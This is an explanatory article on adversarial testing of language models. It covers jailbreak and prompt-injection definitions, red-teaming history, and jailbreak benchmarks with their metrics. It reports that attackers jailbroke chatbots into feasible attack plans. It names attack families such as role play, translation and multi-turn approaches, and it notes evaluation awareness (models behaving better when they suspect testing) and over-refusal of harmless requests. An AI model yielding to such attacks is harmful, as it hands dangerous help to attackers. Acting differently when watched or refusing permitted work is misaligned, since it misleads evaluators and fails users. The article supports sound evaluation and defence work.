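# Adversarial Testing as a Routine Part of AI Model Evaluation, and Its Limits

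## Ordinary benchmarks, red teaming and adversarial benchmarks

Adversarial testing means giving an AI model inputs written to make it fail and recording whether it does. Most of this work concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer whatever a user types. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. Safeguards are everything that stops harmful output, including both training and filters.

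An adversarial prompt is an input written to make a model do something its developer meant to prevent. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt, or a technique for writing such prompts, that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. An AI agent is a model that reads files or web pages and takes actions by itself. In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in that material to take control of the agent.

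Evaluators use ordinary benchmarks, red teaming and adversarial benchmarks to find out how a model behaves. People often confuse the three because they all involve sending text to a model and reading the reply.

An ordinary benchmark is a set of typical inputs with a rule for scoring the answers, and its result is an average. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes benchmarks as standardised, replicable and usually automated, so that anyone can compare results across models and over time. According to Google's developer guide, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, adversarial testing differs in its choice of inputs. A team picks data that resemble what the product will meet in use for a standard evaluation, and data likely to bring out bad behaviour for an adversarial one. The adversarial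 data can include innocuous-looking questions on sensitive subjects like health or religion, which Google calls "implicitly adversarial". A list of bluntly harmful requests is a borderline case. Google would class the requests as adversarial, but they contain no technique for getting round a refusal, and a model's score on them measures its average response to people who ask outright.

Red teaming is an open-ended search for a system's weaknesses, in which people or programs try to make it fail. The findings are mostly descriptions and transcripts. Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?*, is typical. More than 20 specialists in law, policy, security and other fields first probed the underlying model, GPT-4, without Microsoft's mitigations, looking for as many kinds of failure as they could. More than 50 then attacked the application in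 weekly rounds during development, with mitigations built in. They found new risks even though they already had a list of known ones. Microsoft did not regard these rounds as a replacement for measurement at scale, but it used the examples as seeds for its measurement datasets.

An adversarial benchmark is a repeatable, scored test in which evaluators run a specified set of attacks on many models. It combines the hostile inputs of red teaming with the common scoring of a benchmark, but gives evaluators less freedom than red teaming does to follow up on an odd reply. How much less depends on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. Evaluators write fixed attacks in advance and run them unchanged on every model, while an adaptive attacker revises each attempt based on how the model being tested responds.

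People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative information and now increasingly produces numbers, so repeatable tests that produce scores are often called red teaming too. Participants in a December 2024 workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red teaming or adversarial testing.

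### Average-case and worst-case questions

If a model refused 99 of 100 plain harmful requests, an ordinary benchmark would put its failure rate at 1%. But if a single rewording made the model comply with all 100 requests when applied to them, the failure rate would be 100% for an attacker who knew the rewording. Both figures would be correct for the same model with the same safeguards.

A little notation makes the relation exact. Let p be a harmful request, let a(p) be the same request after attack a, and let J be 1 if the model's reply gives the attacker what p asked for and 0 if it does not. Then:

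- average-case failure rate = the mean, over all requests p, of J for the plain request p
- worst-case failure rate = the mean, over all requests p, of the highest J that any available attack a achieves with a(p)

In the example, the average-case rate is 0.01 and the worst-case rate is 1. If the unaltered request counts as one of the attacks, as it does in Chouldechova and colleagues' scheme, the worst-case rate can be anywhere from the average-case rate up to 1.

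The average is a reasonable forecast of what happens when people ask outright and then give up, but a poor one when someone wants the harmful answer and can choose the wording. Once one person has published a rewording that works, others can copy it without any skill.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured such a gap in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one language model write questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answer them, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, mark the offensive replies. The question-writer first generated half a million questions without extra training, and these drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40%, although the chatbot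 and the classifier had not changed. But 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible", because the question-writer kept asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The 40% therefore reflects repeated tests of one weakness and would be a bad estimate of how the chatbot behaves in general.

No evaluator can try every possible input, so a test can find only the worst case among the attacks it contains. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench* that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate against a defended one. An adversarial benchmark therefore measures a rate between the average and the worst case, and better attacks bring it closer to the worst case.

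### The parts of an adversarial test

Every test of this sort assumes a threat model, which states who is attacking and their aim, access, skill and budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks similarly in its terminology for the field, by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A test that suits a casual attacker using a chat window will not suit a funded group that has its own copy of the model.

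The test has six parts, which a harmless example can illustrate. In this example, a publisher of detective novels puts a reading assistant on its website, and the developer has instructed the assistant never to reveal who committed the murder. The threat model is an impatient reader with a free account and no technical skill.

The base request is the harmful request before anyone applies an attack technique to it. In this example, it is "Who killed the colonel?", and the true answer is the doctor. The evaluators write one such question for each of twenty novels. Because all twenty questions ask about murderers, the results can't show whether the assistant would also leak a customer's address.

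**Attacks.** An attack turns the base request into the prompt the assistant receives. The evaluators choose four kinds, say rewording, role play, translation and a gradual approach over several turns. They also send the base request unchanged for comparison, so each request has five versions.

The target of a test may be the bare model or the whole website that uses it, including a filter that deletes murderers' names before the reader sees them. These are different systems, and each may be worth testing. The settings include the version of the model, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the amount of randomness in the replies and their maximum length. Even settings that look trivial can matter. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that changing only the permitted length of the reply could shift the measured success rate of attacks by up to 30% under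 the graders then in use.

The **attempt budget** is the number of tries the attacker gets at each goal. Three tries with each of five versions make fifteen per novel. Replies vary from one run to the next, so the number of tries affects the result. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifteen tries would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

The grader is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. A program that searches replies for the word "doctor" is easy to run, but it will count "I can't say whether it was the doctor" as a success and miss "the man with the stethoscope". It is also unclear how to grade a reply that names the gardener, who is innocent, because the assistant has disobeyed its instructions but spoiled nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion that evaluators care about from the grader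 that stands in for it, and they note that the stand-in is often highly imperfect.

Suppose testers try fifteen times to make an assistant reveal the murderer in each of twenty novels, and a grader gives a verdict on each of the 300 tries. If the assistant reveals seven of the murderers, once each, the attacks achieved 7 of 20 goals (35%) but succeeded in 7 of 300 tries (2.3%). Attack success rate here means the share of harmful goals that the attacks achieved, under a stated number of attempts and a stated grader. Published work also uses the term for other counts, and researchers dispute which comparisons any of these counts can support.

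A low score from these six parts can still mislead. An assistant that refused to discuss books at all would reveal no secrets, so evaluators also send harmless questions ("Which novel should I read first?") and count how often it refuses them, which is called over-refusal. They can also check that the test works by running it on a positive control, a model known to have the fault being tested for. An assistant without the instruction about murderers would serve, and CSET similarly suggests that tests of safeguards might always include an unguarded version of the model. A harder problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. A prompt that no real reader would type may reveal the test, and the assistant may then behave better than it would on the website.

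### History

The term red teaming comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Computer security specialists adopted it for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a specific network or building. CSET describes the practice in that field as relatively mature. An early warning for language models came in 2016, when hostile users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft withdrew the chatbot.

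Two studies from 2022 set the pattern for red teaming language models, one with human attackers and one with automated ones. In the human study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with four levels of protection.

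Some of the models had only a prompt with fourteen sample conversations to steer them towards being helpful, honest and harmless. This had looked like an effective safety measure in the team's earlier work, which used a static set of test prompts, but it made no discernible difference against human attackers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the static test prompts may have been less adversarial than a live conversation.

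The study also showed how much an open search depends on the people doing it. Around 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. The dataset contains no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models were trained partly on code. Company staff also found a class of role-play attacks that was missing from the released data. Agreement among reviewers on which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair.

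Perez and colleagues automated adversarial testing. One model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier checked the answers, so people did not have to write each test by hand. The method complemented human attackers more than it replaced them. In an earlier dataset, 36% of the questions written by paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the machine-written questions. The researchers took this as a sign that people and programs were finding different failures.

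By early 2024 there were many automated attacks and no good way to compare them. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine distinct evaluation setups in earlier papers. Their benchmark, HarmBench, tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences under one procedure, with 510 harmful behaviours and a standard reply length. No attack or defence worked uniformly well. Robustness did not depend on a model's size. This is in slight tension with the 2022 finding that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, though the two studies used different models and attacks.

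JailbreakBench followed the same year with a public store of attack prompts, a leaderboard and 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. Chao and colleagues standardised the scoring but left the form of the attacks open, because they expected a good attack to differ from one defence to the next. Developers were slow to adopt shared safety tests of any kind. By March 2024, evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, according to a count cited in *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024).

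In late 2026, both scored tests and open-ended searches for new attacks are in use. The five-part safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) includes an adversarial test. The security company Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading models, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

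## The argument for attacking every model as a matter of routine

Ordinary benchmarks already measure typical behaviour, and red teams already look for new weaknesses. The argument for adding a standing adversarial test, and running it on every model, has five premises:

1. A model's score on plain requests does not tell anyone how it behaves under attack.
2. People attack deployed models.
3. Models do not become robust just by becoming more capable, so evaluators have to measure robustness separately.
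4. Models differ in robustness by enough to matter to buyers and regulators.
5. One-off red teaming cannot show which of two models is more robust, but a shared test that evaluators repeat on each model can.

If all five premises are true, buyers and regulators need information that they can't get without such a test. Whether that information is worth the resources needed to get it is a separate question. The evidence for the premises is uneven, and it is thinnest on how often people with harmful aims attack deployed models. A shared test also supports comparisons only if its builders get several difficult things right.

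### Plain requests and the same requests under attack

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds shared benchmarks, has tested whether models keep their ordinary safety scores when attacked. In October 2025 it released a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which puts the same harmful requests to the same model twice, first plainly and then with attacks applied.

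The test began with 1,200 base requests in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. Each model answered all of them, and a language model acting as grader labelled each reply as violating or non-violating. A program called the attack generator then applied every attack technique in its collection to every base request. Some techniques wrap the request in a template, such as a fictional scene, and others disguise its wording. The models answered these prompts too, and the same grader labelled the replies.

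The main result is a subtraction:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Suppose a model replies safely to 1,080 of the 1,200 plain requests, or 90%. Applying ten attack techniques to each request would produce 12,000 attack prompts. If the model replies safely to 8,400 of those, its score under attack is 70%, and its Resilience Gap is the difference between the two scores, 20 percentage points.

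The real average, over 39 text models, was almost the same size:

| Hazard category | Safe replies, plain requests (%) | Safe replies under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve categories | 79.9 | 60.1 | 19.8 |
| Hate | 88.9 | 63.2 | 25.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9 | 56.4 | 23.5 |
| Violent crimes | 75.2 | 55.9 | 19.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3 | 52.9 | 6.4 |

All 39 models scored lower under attack. MLCommons announced that no model achieved a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating, which is true of the scores but not of the grades. MLCommons gives each model one of five grades by comparing its rate of violating replies with that of a reference model. A model is graded Good if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, Fair if it is between 1.5 and 3 times, and Poor if it is higher. Under attack, four models kept their grade, 29 dropped one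 grade and six dropped two, including five that went from Good to Poor. A model already graded Poor cannot drop further, so keeping a grade does not always mean that a model resisted the attack.

The gap is also an average over techniques, while an attacker can choose the best one. Suppose a model scores 90% without an attack, nine of ten techniques leave that score unchanged, and the tenth lowers it to zero. The score under attack would be 81% and the gap only 9 points, although anyone who knew the tenth technique would get a harmful answer every time. Goel and colleagues say that their grades do not assess risk, because an attacker only has to succeed once, and that weak techniques in the collection dampen the effect of the strong ones. A gap can also be small because models already do badly on plain requests. This happened with sexual content, which had the smallest gap of the twelve categories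 and also the lowest score under attack.

Some of the measured gap may come from the grader. When Goel and colleagues checked it on attacked versions of 921 items with known answers, it rated 17.1% of the violating replies as safe and 29.7% of the safe ones as violating. On plain requests, it rated 20.1% of all replies as violating, so its false-alarm rate there must have been lower. A grader with a higher false-alarm rate on attacked prompts will produce a gap even if the model's behaviour does not change. Goel and colleagues consider the grader's accuracy too low for a full release, though they found it stable enough to tell stronger models from weaker ones.

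Even a perfectly measured average fall would not quite establish the premise. If every model lost exactly 20 points, evaluators could subtract 20 from the ordinary scores and still know which model was safest under attack. But the models responded very differently to the same technique. With one exception, every technique cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points. On Goel and colleagues' chart, all but one of the techniques also left at least one model with a higher score than it had on plain requests, perhaps because the odd wording confused the model or alerted it. In a smaller trial with five models that read images as well as text, one technique succeeded every time against one model and never against another, a difference that evaluators could not have predicted from the ordinary scores.

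A US government test in spring 2026 showed the same thing in widely used products. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused at first (Brinsa, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, 2026), so a benchmark that stopped at the plain request would have recorded four refusals. But in under 12 hours, the testers got each of them to produce a plan that GAO judged feasible, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

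### Who attacks deployed models

Anyone who can type into a chat window can try a jailbreak. The attacker does not need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data or any knowledge of its internals (MLCommons, 2026). Often the attacker does not need to invent a jailbreak either. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor, and it worked unchanged. According to FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested, from chemical weapons to cyberattacks.

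Many people will attack a model if someone pays them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in the company's prize contest of late November 2026, and 157,308 of those attempts (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything. So most volunteers lack the skill to write their own jailbreaks, but someone using a published one, as in the DeepSeek case, does not need that skill.

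But these people were competing for prizes, and the GAO testers were auditors. Contests can show how many people are able to break a model when invited, but not how many customers of a commercial chatbot try to use it for harm or how often they get something they can use. The companies that hold the usage logs are far better placed to measure both.

The argument can hold despite this uncertainty, because one successful attack is enough to cause serious harm and others can copy a working prompt. But the uncertainty does weaken the case for attacking every model. A model that sorts invoices for twelve employees has few potential attackers, and they would gain little by jailbreaking it. The premise is strongest for models that strangers can reach, including agents that read web pages or emails that strangers wrote.

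### Capability and robustness

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, explained why his team no longer thinks capability is the main driver of robustness. He recalls that when he began, people roughly expected more capable models to be more robust because they would better understand when someone was trying to trick them. On that view, waiting for more capable models would be an easier alternative to testing, and a capability benchmark would also serve as a robustness benchmark.

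The team looked for universal jailbreaks and found one in every system it tried. It used the time an attack took to develop as a rough measure of robustness. An attack on one model took about ten minutes, while an attack on another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The UK government described the improvement as roughly 40-fold in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the expert time needed was rising only for certain models and certain categories of request.

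Davies attributes the rise to targeted work by the companies, such as extra training against attacks and separate classifiers that check the conversation for harmful exchanges.

One is a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan. Davies plotted each model's robustness against its score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and found a weak upward trend. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for just under a tenth of the variation in robustness. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

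GPQA measures only part of a model's capability, and Davies himself calls it flawed. Noise in the robustness scores would also lower R², so differences between safeguards don't explain all of the remaining nine-tenths of the variance. The companies that build the most capable models may also have the most money to spend on protecting them, so even the weak upward trend could be due more to spending than to capability.

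The other piece of evidence avoids most of these problems because it involves only one model. Davies' team needed about five hours to jailbreak it for requests about biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general capability cannot explain this thirtyfold difference, since it was the same in both cases. The company had protected against biological misuse much more heavily than against other harms.

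Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, raise a related objection to safety benchmarks in general. If scores on a safety benchmark merely track capability, the benchmark adds nothing, and a company can present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a report from a company that sells AI security products, cites meta-analyses that found such correlations in many safety benchmarks. The objection is sound wherever the correlation is high. Davies' competition data suggest that adversarial tests escape it for now, but the data cover only particular models in a particular year. Evaluators can easily check by plotting each new set of results against a capability score. If the points ever fell close to a line, there would be much less reason to keep running the test.

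### How much models differ

Every model is worth testing because some are much harder to break than others, as comparisons under common conditions have consistently found. Davies' team jailbroke one company's latest model in about 30 minutes but needed about five hours for another's. In Gray Swan's November contest, attackers broke the weakest model in 11.4% of attempts and the strongest in 0.3%. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that what it would cost to break each of four leading models varies more than a hundredfold.

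Gray Swan also runs fixed sets of private test items on each new release, where the differences are narrower but still clear. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of defeating the safeguards against biological misuse on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 3.3% on GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical misuse, the figures were 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%, respectively. The two OpenAI models are closer to each other than either is to Google's, as one would expect if robustness depends mainly on what a company does to protect its models.

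Whether such differences matter depends on who is attacking. Needing five hours of specialist work would deter a casual attacker, who might well break a model that takes 30 minutes. A funded group could break either model, and the harder one would delay it only a little. The difference therefore matters much more to a regulator worried about large numbers of casual attackers than to one worried about funded groups.

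It also depends on what the buyer wants to prevent. Someone who read only about the five hours in Davies' example would get a badly wrong impression of how the same model handles other requests. Davies thinks this is one reason the public picture is so confusing. A company publishes impressive results for a heavily protected domain, and people quickly post toxic replies they got from the same model in another domain. A school choosing an AI tutor for children needs the results on self-harm and sexual content, and an overall average could mislead it.

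For models with open weights, which anyone can download, the figures apply more narrowly. A person who has the weights can alter them to remove the safeguards, without needing a jailbreak. The summary published with Davies' talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A jailbreak score for an open-weight model is still useful to a business that builds a chatbot on it, because customers can only send the chatbot text, but the score is almost no help in judging what someone could do with a copy of the model.

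Goel and colleagues add a commercial reason for measuring these differences. Some companies fix newly discovered jailbreaks quickly, but they can't prove to customers that they do this better than their competitors. Goel and colleagues argue that without independent measurement, the most secure companies have little incentive to improve. The argument is plausible, though MLCommons, which builds benchmarks, has an interest in people believing it. Nobody has yet shown that buyers switch models because of a jailbreak score.

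### What it takes to compare models

GAO's test shows that a good investigation can be useless for comparing models. GAO randomly assigned each of the four chatbots to one of two scenarios, so two faced questions about explosives and two faced questions about the electrical grid. GAO identified the chatbots only as A to D in its results. That was enough to answer the question GAO had been asked, which was whether people could misuse such products. But a buyer can't tell from the results which chatbot resisted longest, and knowing the names would help little because the tasks differed.

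Other one-off tests have had similar gaps. When Kaiyom and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, the UK institute had recently published results for five language models without naming them. Private evaluators had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but outsiders could not corroborate the findings. No mechanism ensured that anyone ran the available safety benchmarks on the major models.

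Red-team results from different times are also hard to compare. Suppose a red team breaks a model in March, the developer updates it, and a different red team fails to break it in September. The update may have worked, or the second team may have tried different attacks or been less skilled. One of the main arguments for shared benchmarks in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) is that without a common structure, nobody can tell an improvement in the model from a change in the attacks. The paper concludes that ad hoc red teaming is not sufficient assurance for deploying a model.

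A shared test fixes the attacks, the grader and the number of attempts, so that only the model changes. This is the right remedy in principle, but the results depend heavily on which attacks the test's builders chose. Goel and colleagues say this about their own results, since more of the strong techniques would have widened the average gap, and a different mix could have changed the order of the models. Maple and colleagues point out that existing collections are often biased toward famous styles of jailbreak, which crowd out less visible ones that work by different means.

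MLCommons' own progress suggests how hard this is to get right. Version 0.5 could not help buyers, because it covered only open-weight models and withheld their names. MLCommons planned a full version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. In February 2026 it published version 0.7, which contains no new scores and which it explicitly described as not a benchmark release. Version 0.7 classifies attacks by how they manipulate the model, requires every attack prompt to belong to exactly one category, and gives a procedure for building a test from the classification. Maple and colleagues want future results broken down by type of attack, so that developers can see what kinds of weakness their models have and auditors can see which kinds of attack the test covered. They also restrict the method to attacks made in a single message, and exclude long conversations and prompt injection through outside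 documents. A model could therefore do well on the resulting benchmark while being weak against both.

Others now publish results for named models. Gray Swan's tracker has scores for 54 models on its tests of chemical and biological safeguards. Artificial Analysis launched its safety index on December 1, 2026 to help people choose between models, and its score reflects both how well a model refuses harmful requests and how well it answers harmless ones. Cisco wants attack success rates published for every model release, broken down by the attacker's strategy, and suggests that organisations hold back a deployment if a new version does worse than the old one against the most important attacks. Regular, comparable testing is clearly feasible, but the evidence does not show that any one of these tests includes the right attacks, so a buyer would be wise to look at more than one.

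### Security theater and box-ticking

The sharpest criticism of adversarial testing is that it may be for show. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) ask whether red teaming is a silver bullet or "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel protected without protecting them much. A company can announce that experts attacked its model for weeks without saying what they tried, what they found or whether anyone fixed the problems, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether the testing was thorough.

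This complaint is fair for only some red teaming. Davies describes his team finding attacks on systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, reporting them, and working with the companies to fix them. That red teaming was open-ended, with no leaderboard, and it led to repairs. The complaint applies when findings have no consequences, and scored tests don't automatically avoid that problem. They can, however, produce embarrassing results. A developer cannot easily present a success rate of 98–100% for low-skill attackers as reassuring.

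The DeepSeek case also shows the least that a routine test could achieve. Someone had already published the jailbreak that worked on the earlier model, and running it once against the new model would have revealed the problem before release with very little effort. This kind of test requires only a list of known attacks and a rule that somebody must run them on every new model. Software engineers similarly rerun old tests after every change to check that bugs they fixed have not come back.

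Routine testing also carries a risk, because once a test becomes a condition of release or sale, companies have a reason to pass it with as little effort as possible, for instance by training on the published attacks. MLCommons designed its benchmark with auditors in mind. Goel and colleagues map it clause by clause to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI systems, and list the documents to keep: run logs, risk assessments and minutes of management reviews. A company could keep all of these documents and still have a model that any determined attacker could break.

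This could go wrong even with honest intentions if a company followed their suggestion to set a maximum acceptable Resilience Gap for each hazard before release. A model might reply safely to 80% of plain requests and 60% of attacked ones, a gap of 20 points. If its developer improves it to 95% and 65%, the new version is safer on both counts, but the gap grows to 30 points. A company with a limit of 25 would have to reject the better model and keep the worse one. Setting a minimum score under attack instead would avoid this, provided the company also set a limit on over-refusal.

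Goel and colleagues present the benchmark as a tool for continuous monitoring, to be rerun whenever the model is updated or a new class of attack appears. They plan to keep the prompts for version 1.0 hidden, and Gray Swan already keeps its test items private and draws new attacks from its contests. These measures make it harder for a model to pass without being robust, but they also require people to keep finding attacks that are not yet in the test. Davies has seen attackers, including his own team, develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and he expects that to continue. If a company's model passes the same list of attacks every year, that may be mostly because the list is out of date.

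## How attacks are chosen for a standing test

Evaluators mostly get new attacks in four ways: writing them in-house, copying them from public collections, paying outsiders to compete at finding them, and generating them with a language model. The choice affects both how low the scores go and which models rank highest.

### Four sources of attacks

Staff-written attacks give the evaluator the most control. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, had experienced red teamers write more than 1,010 prompts for its benchmark, *FORTRESS*. The prompts, 500 of them public, cover weapons, political violence and terrorism, and financial and other crime. Each has its own marking scheme of four to seven yes-or-no questions (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). Few evaluators could take such care over a hundred thousand prompts. A small team also has shared habits, and if nobody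 on it thinks of a technique, every model will look safe against that technique.

Public collections of attack prompts cost almost nothing to use, and anyone can repeat the test. But developers can read them too, and a model may score well because its developer trained it on those prompts. Old collections also stop distinguishing between models. Stanford AIMS, which publishes benchmark results item by item, labels two well-known public sets as saturated, meaning that most models now do so well on them that the scores are not very informative.

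One of the two prompt sets comes from a 2022 study in which Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* lists results for 81 models on 995 prompts from those conversations. The workers adapted their attacks to the replies of Anthropic's models at the time, but the prompts stay fixed when an evaluator replays them to a different model years later. The other set consists of harmful requests that Mazeika and colleagues collected for HarmBench. Kaiyom and colleagues originally chose HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaking techniques work, but the results that Stanford AIMS labels as saturated come from sending the requests without any such technique. These results show that models have learned to refuse plain requests, but they don't measure how the models would do under HarmBench's attacks.

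Competitions bring in people an evaluator would never have thought to hire. Kahn reports that the most successful attacker in Gray Swan's early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contestants see how a model responds and revise their attacks, so their attacks are usually stronger than those written in advance. But contest rules can exclude some attacks. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* let participants use AI tools to draft jailbreaks but banned scripts that send messages automatically, which rules out any attack that needs thousands of rapid tries. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to attack the newest systems, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. If contest success rates fall over the next few years, a shortage of skilled attackers could be part of the reason.

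Generating attacks automatically, as MLCommons does to measure the Resilience Gap, provides enough of them, but they may lack variety. A language model with no constraints on what it writes may find one weakness and target it repeatedly, as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model did with questions about invisibility. A thousand such prompts provide little more information than ten, but all thousand count toward the average.

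Some evaluators search for a working attack on each model separately, often by combining known techniques, rather than using a shared list. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for instance, ranks models by how much a reliable jailbreak costs.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Most published tests mix several sources. Four of the five components of the Artificial Analysis Safety Index are public evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. FORTRESS-AA uses Scale AI's benchmark, and OR-Bench-AA is named after a public collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth component, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether a model still refuses under common adversarial techniques.

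Artificial Analysis combines two rates into one score:

Safety score = w × (share of harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (share of harmless requests answered)

The weight w is above one half, because Artificial Analysis gives refusals priority in view of how serious the harms are. The harmless requests are there to catch over-refusal, and how well they do so depends on w. Here are four invented models, scored with two possible weights:

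| Invented model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Score if w = 0.6 | Score if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| Careful | 85 | 99 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| Lenient | 50 | 98 | 69.2 | 54.8 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 40.0 | 10.0 |

The careful model wins easily at a weight of 0.6, where the useless model, which refuses everything, comes third, but the useless model wins at a weight of 0.9. So including harmless requests does not guarantee a sensible ranking. If w is the weight, a model beats the useless one only if (1 − w) times the share of harmless requests it answers is larger than w times the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. For the careful model, these two values are 0.396 and 0.09 at the lower weight, and 0.099 and 0.135 at the higher one.

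A weighted mean also gives a model that refuses everything a score of w, even though that model is useless. Multiplying the two rates would give it zero, but would also give zero to a model that answers everything. Many people would think a model that helps with nerve agents is much worse than one that helps with nothing.

The harmless requests have to be close to the harmful ones, or the check is too easy, since even an overcautious model will answer a question about pancakes. Artificial Analysis therefore uses harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. Scale AI pairs each attack with a harmless prompt on a similar topic, such as a request for the history of a crime beside a request for a plan to repeat it. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* describes an older set that works in the opposite direction, starting with harmless prompts that sound dangerous and adding unsafe prompts that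 resemble them. The harmless prompts catch models that react to alarming words regardless of what the user wants.

Scale AI's results from September 2025 show how much over-refusal can matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average risk score of the 26 models, 13.0 out of 100, but it refused 21.1% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 had a slightly higher risk score, 16.0, and refused only 7.4%. DeepSeek R1 refused just 0.5% but had a risk score of 74.4. Scale AI ranks models by risk and lists over-refusal beside it. If it had combined safety (100 minus the risk score) with the share of harmless prompts answered, using the invented 60–40 weights, o3 would have come first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seventh.

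Artificial Analysis limited the first version of the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including chemical and biological weapons, child abuse, self-harm and offensive hacking. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because too much depends on context. Its list for future versions includes malicious tool calls by agents, non-consensual sexual imagery, more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks. Starting with the clearest cases is reasonable, since people who disagreed about what counts as harmful would otherwise dispute the scores too. But it makes the index a poor guide for, say, a bank that wants to know whether customers could trick its chatbot into revealing account details.

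The index also covers only common attack techniques, so a good score is weak evidence that a model would withstand a specialist who had a week to attack it.

### Closed models with filters, open models without

In the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. Every score therefore reflects the model's training, but only a closed model's score also reflects any filters its developer has added.

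Suppose two models have had identical training and each refuses 80% of harmful requests. One company puts its model behind a filter that catches three quarters of the harmful requests the model would have answered, so its service stops 95% of all harmful requests. The other company releases its model's weights, and its model scores 80%. The 15-point difference comes from the filter and doesn't show that the second company trained its model less carefully.

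Artificial Analysis explains this choice by saying that the test simulates how a motivated attacker could approach each model. Such an attacker can't switch off the filters on a closed service, but can download an open model and run it without any. This is a fair comparison of what the two attackers would face. The unfiltered result also matters to companies that run open models themselves. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, pointed out in an interview about the company's own tests that a business hosting an open model for its employees will want to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

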